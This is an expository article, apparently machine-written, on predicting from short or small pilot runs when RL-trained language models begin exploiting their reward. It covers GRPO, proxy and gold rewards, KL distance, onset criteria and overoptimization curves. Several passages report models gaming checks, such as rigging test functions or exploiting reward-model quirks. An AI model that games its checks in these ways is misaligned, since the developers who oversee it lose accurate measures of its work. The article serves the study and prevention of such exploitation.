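# Predicting from short training runs when a model will begin to exploit its reward

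## Background: rewards, pilot runs and what counts as onset

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-rated ones more likely. Companies that build large language models first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics, programming and conversation. This training raises the score but does not always raise the quality the score is meant to measure, because a model can also gain score without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward exploitation, or reward hacking. In some runs it appears almost at once, and in others it becomes common only after hundreds of steps of apparently sound progress. A full run can be very expensive, so developers have good reason to ask whether they can use a short or small run to predict when exploitation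 will begin in the full one.

### The training loop

In each training step, the model receives a batch of tasks and writes several answers to each. The answers to a task differ because the model picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes. Each answer is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, called the reward. An algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the changed model receives the next batch. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek described a run of 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

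DeepSeek used an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each rollout with that estimate. GRPO does without the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of rollout i is

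A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*COPO* (2025) explains that training makes rollouts that score above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 16 times, and one rollout passes the tests (reward 1) while fifteen fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success has an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. If eight had passed, each success would have had an advantage of only +1. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all sixteen had passed, or none, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, apart from the effect of a penalty described below.

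Because the formula contains only the rewards, a rollout that passes by tampering with the tests receives the same advantage as one that passes by solving the problem. An exploit is reinforced only when its reward is above the average for rollouts on the same task, so a successful exploit earns no advantage on a task that the model already solves honestly every time.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

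The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests (small programs that check other programs) for working code. The gold reward is a better measure of what the developer wanted. Researchers use it to check a run but not to train the model.

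Some proxies are learned, such as a reward model, which is a neural network trained on many pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred, to give new answers a numerical score. A model trained to raise that score also learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. It happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it began to mention them often.

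Other proxies are automatic checks, which compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against test cases. DeepSeek chose checks for mathematics, code and logic because it had seen models exploit learned reward models in large runs. For general conversation, which has no such check, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. But models can exploit automatic checks too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose instructions mentioned a test function without showing it. A model could write that function itself, make it accept anything, and receive full reward for a wrong program.

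The gold reward is usually scarce because human judgement costs too much to collect at every step, so experimenters build substitutes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized against the smaller ones. The gold reward at first rose along with the proxy. It then fell while the proxy kept rising, a stage called overoptimization. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained on an incomplete set of unit tests with known loopholes and kept the complete set as gold. Experimenters who plant a loophole know what to look for, but developers in ordinary runs often have neither a full gold measure nor a list of the exploits.

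### KL distance

Training steps are a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since a step can be large or small. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the trained model π and the starting model π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It equals the logarithm of the factor by which training changed an answer's probability, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

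Suppose the starting model exploits the reward in 1% of rollouts and answers honestly in the other 99%. If training raises the exploit rate to 50% and changes nothing else, the KL distance is 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. At 10% it is 0.14 nats, and at 2% it is only 0.004, even though the exploit rate has doubled. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL distance, and that other changes add KL distance without affecting either reward.

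Within one method of training, KL distance is still a useful measure. Gao and colleagues found that when nothing limited it, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew roughly linearly. Many recipes limit it by subtracting a multiple of the KL distance from the quantity that training maximizes. The distance in this penalty need not be measured from the starting model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps, so its penalty limited recent change rather than total change.

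### The forecasting problem

A recipe consists of all the choices that define a run, including the starting model, the tasks and their order, the number of rollouts per task, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The full run has T steps, and the hack rate H_t is the share of rollouts at step t that exploit the reward. Onset is the first step that meets a stated criterion, such as H_t ≥ 50%.

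A forecaster sees a pilot up to a cut at step c. The record can include the proxy reward, the KL distance and the text of the rollouts at every step, as well as saved copies of the model that the forecaster can prompt or examine. It includes the hack rate only if someone has a detector for the exploit, and the gold reward only where someone has measured it. The forecaster must use this record and the full run's recipe to give a probability distribution for the step of onset, including the probability that onset does not come before step T.

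The forecast has to be a distribution because onset varies between runs of the same recipe. Sampling is random, and an early lucky rollout can change the rest of the run. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, split the ten runs into two sets of five, and compared the median onsets of the two sets. Averaged over many such splits, the medians differed by about 24%. Forecasting a single step would therefore imply more precision than even a full rehearsal of the run could provide.

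A pilot can fall short of the full run in three ways:

- It can have fewer steps. The recipe is the same and the developer stops early, so the forecaster must extend the record in time.
- It can use a smaller model. Deng and colleagues used runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast runs of one with 4 billion, which cost nearly four times as much computing each.
- It can follow a different recipe, with the tasks in another order, say, or 16 rollouts per task where the full run will have 64.

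These gaps can occur together. Deng and colleagues also set a stricter version of the task, in which the forecaster sees no training under the target recipe and has only other runs and a sample of answers from the untrained starting model.

Some runs are censored, meaning they end before onset. In one experiment from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that sells reinforcement learning tools, a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was secretly rewarded for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% at step 100, where the run stopped. If onset is defined as the word appearing in 50% of stories, it lies somewhere after step 100, but we can't tell how far after. Deng and colleagues treat the last step of a censored run as its onset, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes onset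 look earlier than it was.

### When does exploitation begin?

Researchers place onset at very different points in training. The experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest the peak of the gold reward. More training improves what the developer wanted until that peak, so this criterion is useful for deciding when to stop. But it requires measuring the gold reward throughout training, and developers can recognize the peak only once the decline after it is distinguishable from noise.

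The other common criteria use the hack rate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study at the AI company Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 2% of episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt. That is early enough to act on but sensitive to chance. With 256 rollouts in a step, a true rate of 1% will show up as 2% or more about one step in twenty, so the first crossing may be due to chance. Beigi and colleagues require at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, which rules out most chance crossings. Deng and colleagues use 50%, the point at which exploits become the majority. Prime Intellect also uses 50%. With any fixed threshold, a behavior can already be above it before training starts. One of the words Prime Intellect tracked, "whisper", appeared in 84% of the forest stories before training, so its onset was step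 0.

Equal hack rates also don't always mean the same thing. Beigi and colleagues count a program as an exploit if it passes at least 80% of the proxy tests and less than 10% of the gold tests. In their test-writing experiment, Deng and colleagues count some correct programs as exploits, if the test function that comes with them is rigged or too weak. The two rules could give quite different hack rates for the same batch of rollouts.

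The choice of threshold changes the onset date more when the exploit spreads slowly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model as the judge and added a bonus for a planted bias, such as one toward self-praise. They dated onset using both the gap between the reward with and without the bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the planted feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds on each of six runs. In five runs, the earliest and latest onset dates were 4 to 46 steps apart. In the sixth, which rewarded a rigid three-part layout that was hard for the model to produce, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

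To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a model trains on programming tasks where every exploit passes the tests and every other passing program is correct. The gold reward is then the share of rollouts that pass minus the share that exploit.

| Step | Proxy reward (passes the tests) | Hack rate | Gold reward (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 20 | 38% | 0% | 38% |
| 40 | 45% | 1% | 44% |
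| 60 | 51% | 3% | 48% |
| 80 | 57% | 6% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 13% | 49% |
| 120 | 69% | 27% | 42% |
| 140 | 68% | 22% | 46% |
| 160 | 74% | 34% | 40% |
| 180 | 80% | 45% | 35% |
| 200 | 86% | 58% | 28% |

The 2% criterion puts onset at step 60, and the gold reward peaks at step 80. The hack rate first exceeds 25% at step 120 but then drops back, so the rule requiring two consecutive evaluations above 25% puts onset at step 160, which an observer can't confirm until step 180. The share of rollouts with exploits reaches half at step 200. A forecaster who looked at the first 40 steps and predicted onset at step 70 would be off by 10 steps under the first two criteria, 90 under the third and 130 under the fourth. The proxy reward, the one curve every developer has, rises almost throughout and doesn't indicate onset under any of these criteria.

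The gold peak in this run comes when the hack rate is only 6%, because exploits then begin to increase faster than passing programs overall. If honest learning were faster and the hack rates were the same, the peak would come later or not at all. Unlike a hack-rate threshold, the peak therefore depends on honest learning as well as exploitation.

Real runs show the same spread. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the gold reward peaked near step 100, and the run met the 25% criterion at about step 164. At step 180 the hack rate was still around 40%, below the 50% threshold. Part of the delay occurred because, before outright exploits took over, the model wrote more and more programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests. These programs lowered the gold reward without counting as exploits. A forecast of "onset" for that run could miss by more than 60 steps just because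 the forecaster and the reader used different criteria.

Even when researchers agree on what counts as onset, they disagree about what the early part of a run can predict. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a smooth curve as KL distance grows, which suggests fitting that curve to the early part of a run and predicting where it will peak. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports the more pessimistic view that an exploit can spread so soon after the model discovers it that the training curves give no useful warning. Deng and colleagues simulate the training process, using other runs to learn how the rollouts sampled at one step change the model's behaviour at the next. Beigi and colleagues measure precursors that can appear while exploits are still rare, such as a model's growing ability to explain what the tests fail to check.

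## The case for fitting a smooth curve

The smooth curve that Gao and colleagues found for the gold reward depends on only two numbers. A developer who could work them out from a few early measurements could calculate the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks, then use the rate at which KL distance grows to estimate when the run would get there. Researchers already forecast capability in a similar way. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a curve fitted to the first part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely matched the run's later performance.

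### A gold standard cheap enough to measure

Fitting a curve to the gold reward takes many measurements, each precise enough to show small differences. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained language models from the GPT-3 family on human-written demonstrations and had them write pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. The large reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

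They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization, without a KL penalty in most runs. The policy, meaning the model that writes the answers, usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

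The curves are smooth only because each point averages over many questions. Gao and colleagues give results for a single riddle, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A forecaster who measured the gold score on only a handful of prompts would see jumps like these rather than a trend.

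An artificial gold standard also cannot reproduce runs that go wrong because people's labels differ from what they want, since its labels define what is good. The gold and proxy models may share errors because they are the same kind of network. Gao and colleagues point out both limits. They saw similar-looking curves in a second environment, but the formulas below come from this one.

### Two formulas and their peaks

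Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and set the average gold reward of the starting policy to zero. With a and b as constants to be estimated, the gold reward R is

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Near the start of training, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. A small policy change of size ε changes the expected reward roughly in proportion to ε, because the starting policy is not already at a maximum of the reward. KL distance is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows in proportion to ε². *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives this argument and reports a roughly linear relationship between reward and the square root of KL distance in actual training.

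The constant b describes how the gold reward bends away from that line. Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting answers with high proxy rewards then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of each proxy gain that is real equals

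variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the error and the gold reward have equal variances, half the gain in proxy reward is real. This error makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but never makes it fall. When the gold reward does fall, the most likely cause is that the policy has started to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives an example from a policy trained against a single reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that the airport was a major hub.

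Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to this second error. If they are right, the reward model's scores become less accurate gradually as the policy moves away from familiar answers, and this bends the curve well before the peak. The early part of the curve would then contain evidence about the decline, which is the main reason to think curve fitting could work.

Recent theory supports the best-of-n shape close to the start. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered an idealized optimizer that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t·r), where r is its proxy reward and t is the strength of optimization. For small t, they proved that the gain in gold reward is approximately

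A·√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n formula with a = A and b = −B. The first coefficient is √2 times the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The second depends on whether answers with unusual proxy rewards are better or worse than average. It also includes a correction for a lopsided distribution of proxy rewards. A developer can estimate both coefficients from rated answers before any optimization. In four tests on human-rated text, Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including the second term reduced the average error by 6% to 34%.

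But they checked these predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers typically uses about 0.19. They also warn that a negative B means the gain is slowing, not that it will later become a loss. In a small training experiment scored by a second reward model, the policy achieved only about half the gain of the idealized optimizer. The theory explains why the curve should start out this way, but the evidence that it keeps the same form out to a peak several nats away still comes from Gao and colleagues' measurements.

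Each formula peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, or d = exp(a/b − 1).

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Location of the peak | d = a/(2b) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
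| Point where all the gain is gone | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |
| Invented example | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 1, b = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats | d = 4.48, or 20.1 nats |

(One caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score. That is where the maximum lies; the score there is a²/(4b).)

The decline after the peak is more gradual in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

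Suppose the run in the second example has no KL penalty, so d grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that it reaches d = 1 at step 100. The gold reward should then peak near step 448 and fall back to its starting level near step 1,218. A developer who stopped a pilot at step 200 and knew a and b exactly could predict both points, but small errors in a or b would change the predictions substantially.

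The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably does not hold there. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried replacing it with a power of d. This added a third constant to estimate, and the best fits had small powers, for which the curve closely resembles the logarithmic one. They chose the logarithm because of these results and did not derive it from a theory of training.

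Both formulas also assume that the gold reward has one peak and does not recover later. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that under best-of-n, the average gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. They state the theorem for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose good answers fall in two bands of proxy reward, one between the 20th and 60th percentiles and the other between the 99.8th and 99.95th. Best-of-n then returns a good answer about 40% of the time at n = 1, 4% at n = 30, 47% at n = 1,000 and less than 1% at n = 10,000. The theorem holds if answer quality reverses at most once as the proxy reward rises. That is a reasonable assumption for a reward model that judges ordinary answers well and extreme ones badly, but a developer would have to check it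 for a particular proxy.

### What moves the peak

Curve fitting would be even more useful if a and b changed predictably from one recipe to another. A developer could then estimate them in cheap experiments and calculate the peak of an expensive run. Gao and colleagues tested whether a and b change predictably with several parts of the recipe.

The constants followed the clearest pattern when the size of the reward model varied. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, while b fell as the reward model grew, which moves the predicted peak further out. A developer could therefore test several small reward models and estimate the peak for a larger one before training it.

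The amount of preference data had a less regular effect, and a and b did not follow a trend clean enough to predict their values for a larger dataset. Using a reward model with 12 million parameters, Gao and colleagues found little benefit from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Going over the same data four times did not improve the gold reward.

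The most encouraging result for a developer who wants to use a small model as a pilot is that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance. The larger policy started at a higher level and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. It also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps. A small pilot might therefore predict the KL distance at which a larger run will peak, but the developer would need a separate estimate of how quickly the larger policy covers that distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

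A later experiment shows that the step at which a policy peaks can transfer poorly from small models to large ones. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose the better of two drafts. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold ratings. When the judge in the training loop had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before giving its verdict, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. A developer who used the smallest policy's peak to predict the largest policy's would have been more than 300 steps late. With judges that gave a verdict immediately, the two larger policies peaked only after step 400. These peaks are measured in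 steps, and the training algorithm was different, so they do not directly contradict the finding about KL distance.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty changed when the gold reward stopped improving, but not how much gold reward the policy had at a given KL distance, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on other training settings. If it holds in another recipe, the developer can use the same curve for different penalties and only needs to re-estimate how KL distance grows with steps. A strong enough penalty could hold the policy short of the peak indefinitely, in which case the developer should forecast no decline.

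Changing the method of optimization makes the KL distances incomparable. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more before it began to overoptimize. A pilot using best-of-n, which needs no training, therefore does not give the KL distance at which reinforcement learning will peak. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself.

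The formula also gives a prediction for developers who collect new preferences partway through training and retrain the reward model. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the rounds gives

R = k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = k·exp(a/b − 1), which is k times as far out as with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four rounds with small open models. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, which is consistent with the formula. But the reward models also became more robust, so a and b probably did not stay constant. For most versions of the method, the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization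 remained after the fourth.

### How far the predictions went beyond the data

Gao and colleagues tested both formulas outside the range they had used for fitting, but the two tests were not equally demanding.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold reward well in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was a genuine advance prediction, because the formula was chosen before anyone had seen the later data. The experiment extended the range by about 70% in nats, but by about 30% in d, the variable the formula uses (from about 2.4 to 3.2).

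For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and compared it with the rest. The later data already existed, and they had chosen the formula after experimenting with all their curves. They had also rejected the version with ln(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated badly. The test therefore shows that early data can fix the constants of a formula already chosen to suit the whole curve, but not that the researchers could have chosen the formula from early data alone. The paper plots the comparison but doesn't report the size of the error. The best-of-n formula was therefore tested better, but a developer planning a long training run needs the one for reinforcement learning.

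The researchers also advised caution about extrapolating to more capable models. They did not think their own models could deliberately manipulate a reward, and they expected that the trends might not hold for models that could.

The next substantial test of the formula used direct alignment algorithms, which many developers were using by 2024. These algorithms train a model to favor the preferred answer in each pair without first training a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

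These models also overoptimized, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL distance increased. The reinforcement learning formula, which includes a logarithm, fit this pattern with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in the square root of KL distance, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the one with the logarithm. The experiment therefore supports a smooth rise and fall but doesn't show which of these two formulas is right.

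Rafailov and colleagues combined runs with different constraints in each curve, using the final models and, in a second version, four intermediate checkpoints as well. The curve therefore describes what a developer can expect from choosing a looser or tighter constraint, not from extending a single run. Many individual runs reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data.

Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest in KL distance and its performance began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three algorithms. This may be because a direct alignment algorithm uses the model itself as an implicit reward model, so a larger model also means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models delay the decline.

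### How much distance the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) approached this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by asking how much any policy could gain from a given number of comparisons.

Their mathematical model treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of those answers suitable. The policy sees M comparisons between pairs of answers and can move at most K nats from a base policy that chooses without knowing the rewards. Its expected gain is then at most

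σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and keeps the smaller bound. The first uses a general inequality: the mean of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL distance plus the logarithm of the mean of e^f under the old one. Take f to be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. The base policy's choices do not depend on the rewards, so for normally distributed rewards the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

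gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains the familiar growth with the square root of KL distance.

The second bound depends on the number of answers compared, not on KL distance. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about whether any other answer is better than average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of them could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws. A similar calculation, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, limits this to σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

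Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, rank them, and have the policy pick the best suitable one it can reach within its KL budget. The policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the maximum when both the data and the budget are large. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

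In this model, more comparisons make further optimization worthwhile, but very slowly. Moving further than ln(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise the maximum gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, and multiplying the number by ten raises the limit by at most 2.3 nats. If the limit is 6 nats, the largest possible gain is about 3.46σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that gain to about 3.66σ, an increase of less than 6%.

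To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used best-of-n with every proxy, trying many values of n. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, and fitted the curve

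peak gain = a + b·√(ln M)

where a and b are new constants, unrelated to the earlier ones. With noiseless labels, the curve explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy the figure was 99.2%, against 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M, without the square root, did almost as well at 99.0%. The larger proxies favored the square root more clearly. When the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that Choi and colleagues had studied made little difference.

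Each fit used only ten proxies, and the researchers did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The results are still good evidence that the best achievable gain grows slowly and regularly with the data. A developer could use such a curve to judge whether another 100,000 comparisons are worth collecting.

The bound would not tell the developer when the gold reward will start to fall. It levels off at large KL distances and never declines, so a run can satisfy it whether its gold reward starts to fall after 2 nats or stays level until 20. In the construction that nearly achieves the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the two are equal on average and overoptimization does not occur. In the experiments, the researchers found each peak by measuring the gold reward at every n, and then fitted its height rather than its location. The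 formula could serve as a rough limit on useful KL distance, but that limit depends on p, which a developer has no obvious way to measure. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 13.3 nats if every answer suits every prompt and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does.

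## What a run cut short leaves undetermined

A pilot run normally stops while the gold reward is still rising, so the developer has to predict a downturn from data that show only the rise. Curve fitting can do this only if the rising part of the curve determines both constants in the formula and the rest of the run follows the same formula.

### How far the fitted peak can move

Under the reinforcement learning formula, R = d(a − b·ln d), the gold reward peaks at a KL distance of

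exp(2(a/b − 1))

The ratio a/b is in an exponent, so a small error in it can move the predicted peak a long way. The peak is at about 55 nats if the ratio is 3 and about 99 if it is 3.3, so a 10% error moves it by 82%. More distant peaks are harder to predict, and at a ratio of 5 the same 10% error multiplies the predicted distance by 2.7. For best-of-n, the peak is at (a/2b)², and a 10% error moves it by only 21%.

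Early data usually fix a well and b poorly. Dividing the formula by d gives

R/d = a − b·ln d

which is a straight line when plotted against ln d. At d = 1, ln d is zero, so the gold reward equals a whatever b is. A pilot that passes 1 nat therefore measures a almost directly. But b is the slope of the line, and estimating a slope takes measurements over a wide range of ln d. Going from d = 1 to d = 2 widens the range by 0.69, and widening it by another 0.69 means going on to d = 4.

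Suppose a pilot without a KL penalty reaches d = 1 at step 100 and stops at step 200. The table compares two curves the developer might fit to the pilot. Curve A has a = 1.00 and b = 0.33, and curve B has a = 0.98 and b = 0.28.

| Step | KL distance (nats) | Gold reward, curve A | Gold reward, curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
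| 200 (pilot stops) | 4 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| 400 | 16 | 2.17 | 2.37 |
| 800 | 64 | 2.51 | 3.18 |
| 1,200 | 144 | 2.16 | 3.41 |
| 1,600 | 256 | 1.36 | 3.26 |

Curve A peaks near step 760, at 58 nats, and curve B near step 1,220, at 148 nats. By step 1,600, curve A has fallen below its level at the end of the pilot, while curve B is still close to its maximum. During the pilot, the two curves never differ by more than 0.03. Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to have a variance of 1, so an average over 1,000 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.03. Scoring 1,000 answers at each of these four steps would therefore not reliably distinguish the curves.

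Scoring 10,000 answers at each step would cut the standard error to 0.01, enough to separate these two curves, but it would reduce only the random error. The logarithmic formula is unreliable close to the starting model, and some of a pilot's measurements come from there. If the formula is wrong by 0.03 at those points, the developer could fit curve B to a run that will follow curve A, however many answers they score.

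Choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger error in the predicted peak than misjudging the constants. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the logarithmic one. Fitting that quadratic to curve A's four pilot values by least squares gives R = d(1.26 − 0.25·d), which is within 0.05 of all four and peaks at 6.4 nats, near step 250. The same pilot is therefore compatible with a peak at step 250, 760 or 1,220, and only the first is close to where the data end.

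### From KL distance to training steps

A developer who knew the peak in nats would still need to know when the run will reach it. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL distance grow roughly quadratically with the number of steps. One would expect this if successive updates push the model in much the same direction, because the change in the parameters is then proportional to the number of steps, and KL distance grows with the square of that change. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL distance would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

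The pilot in the example reached a KL distance of 4 nats at step 200. If KL distance keeps growing quadratically, the run reaches curve A's peak at 58 nats near step 760. If growth becomes linear from step 200, at the rate it had reached by then, the run reaches the peak near step 1,550. If KL distance levels off before 58 nats, the run never reaches the peak. Gao and colleagues saw KL distance level off under their stronger KL penalties.

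Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. They point out that this slows the growth of KL distance from the starting model if the implementation is well tuned. They do not know why it seems to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty does.

The learning rate has the most obvious effect on timing. Doubling it halves the number of steps needed to cover a given KL distance if updates keep pushing in one direction, and cuts the number to a quarter if their directions are random. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a time scale from the training settings. It treats the average training reward as a weight on a damped spring that moves toward a resting point. In the simplest case, the reward closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at every step. That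 fraction is proportional to the learning rate and to a stiffness that depends on the KL penalty. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, and in the paper's equations, raising it from 0 to 0.9 makes the approach about ten times as fast.

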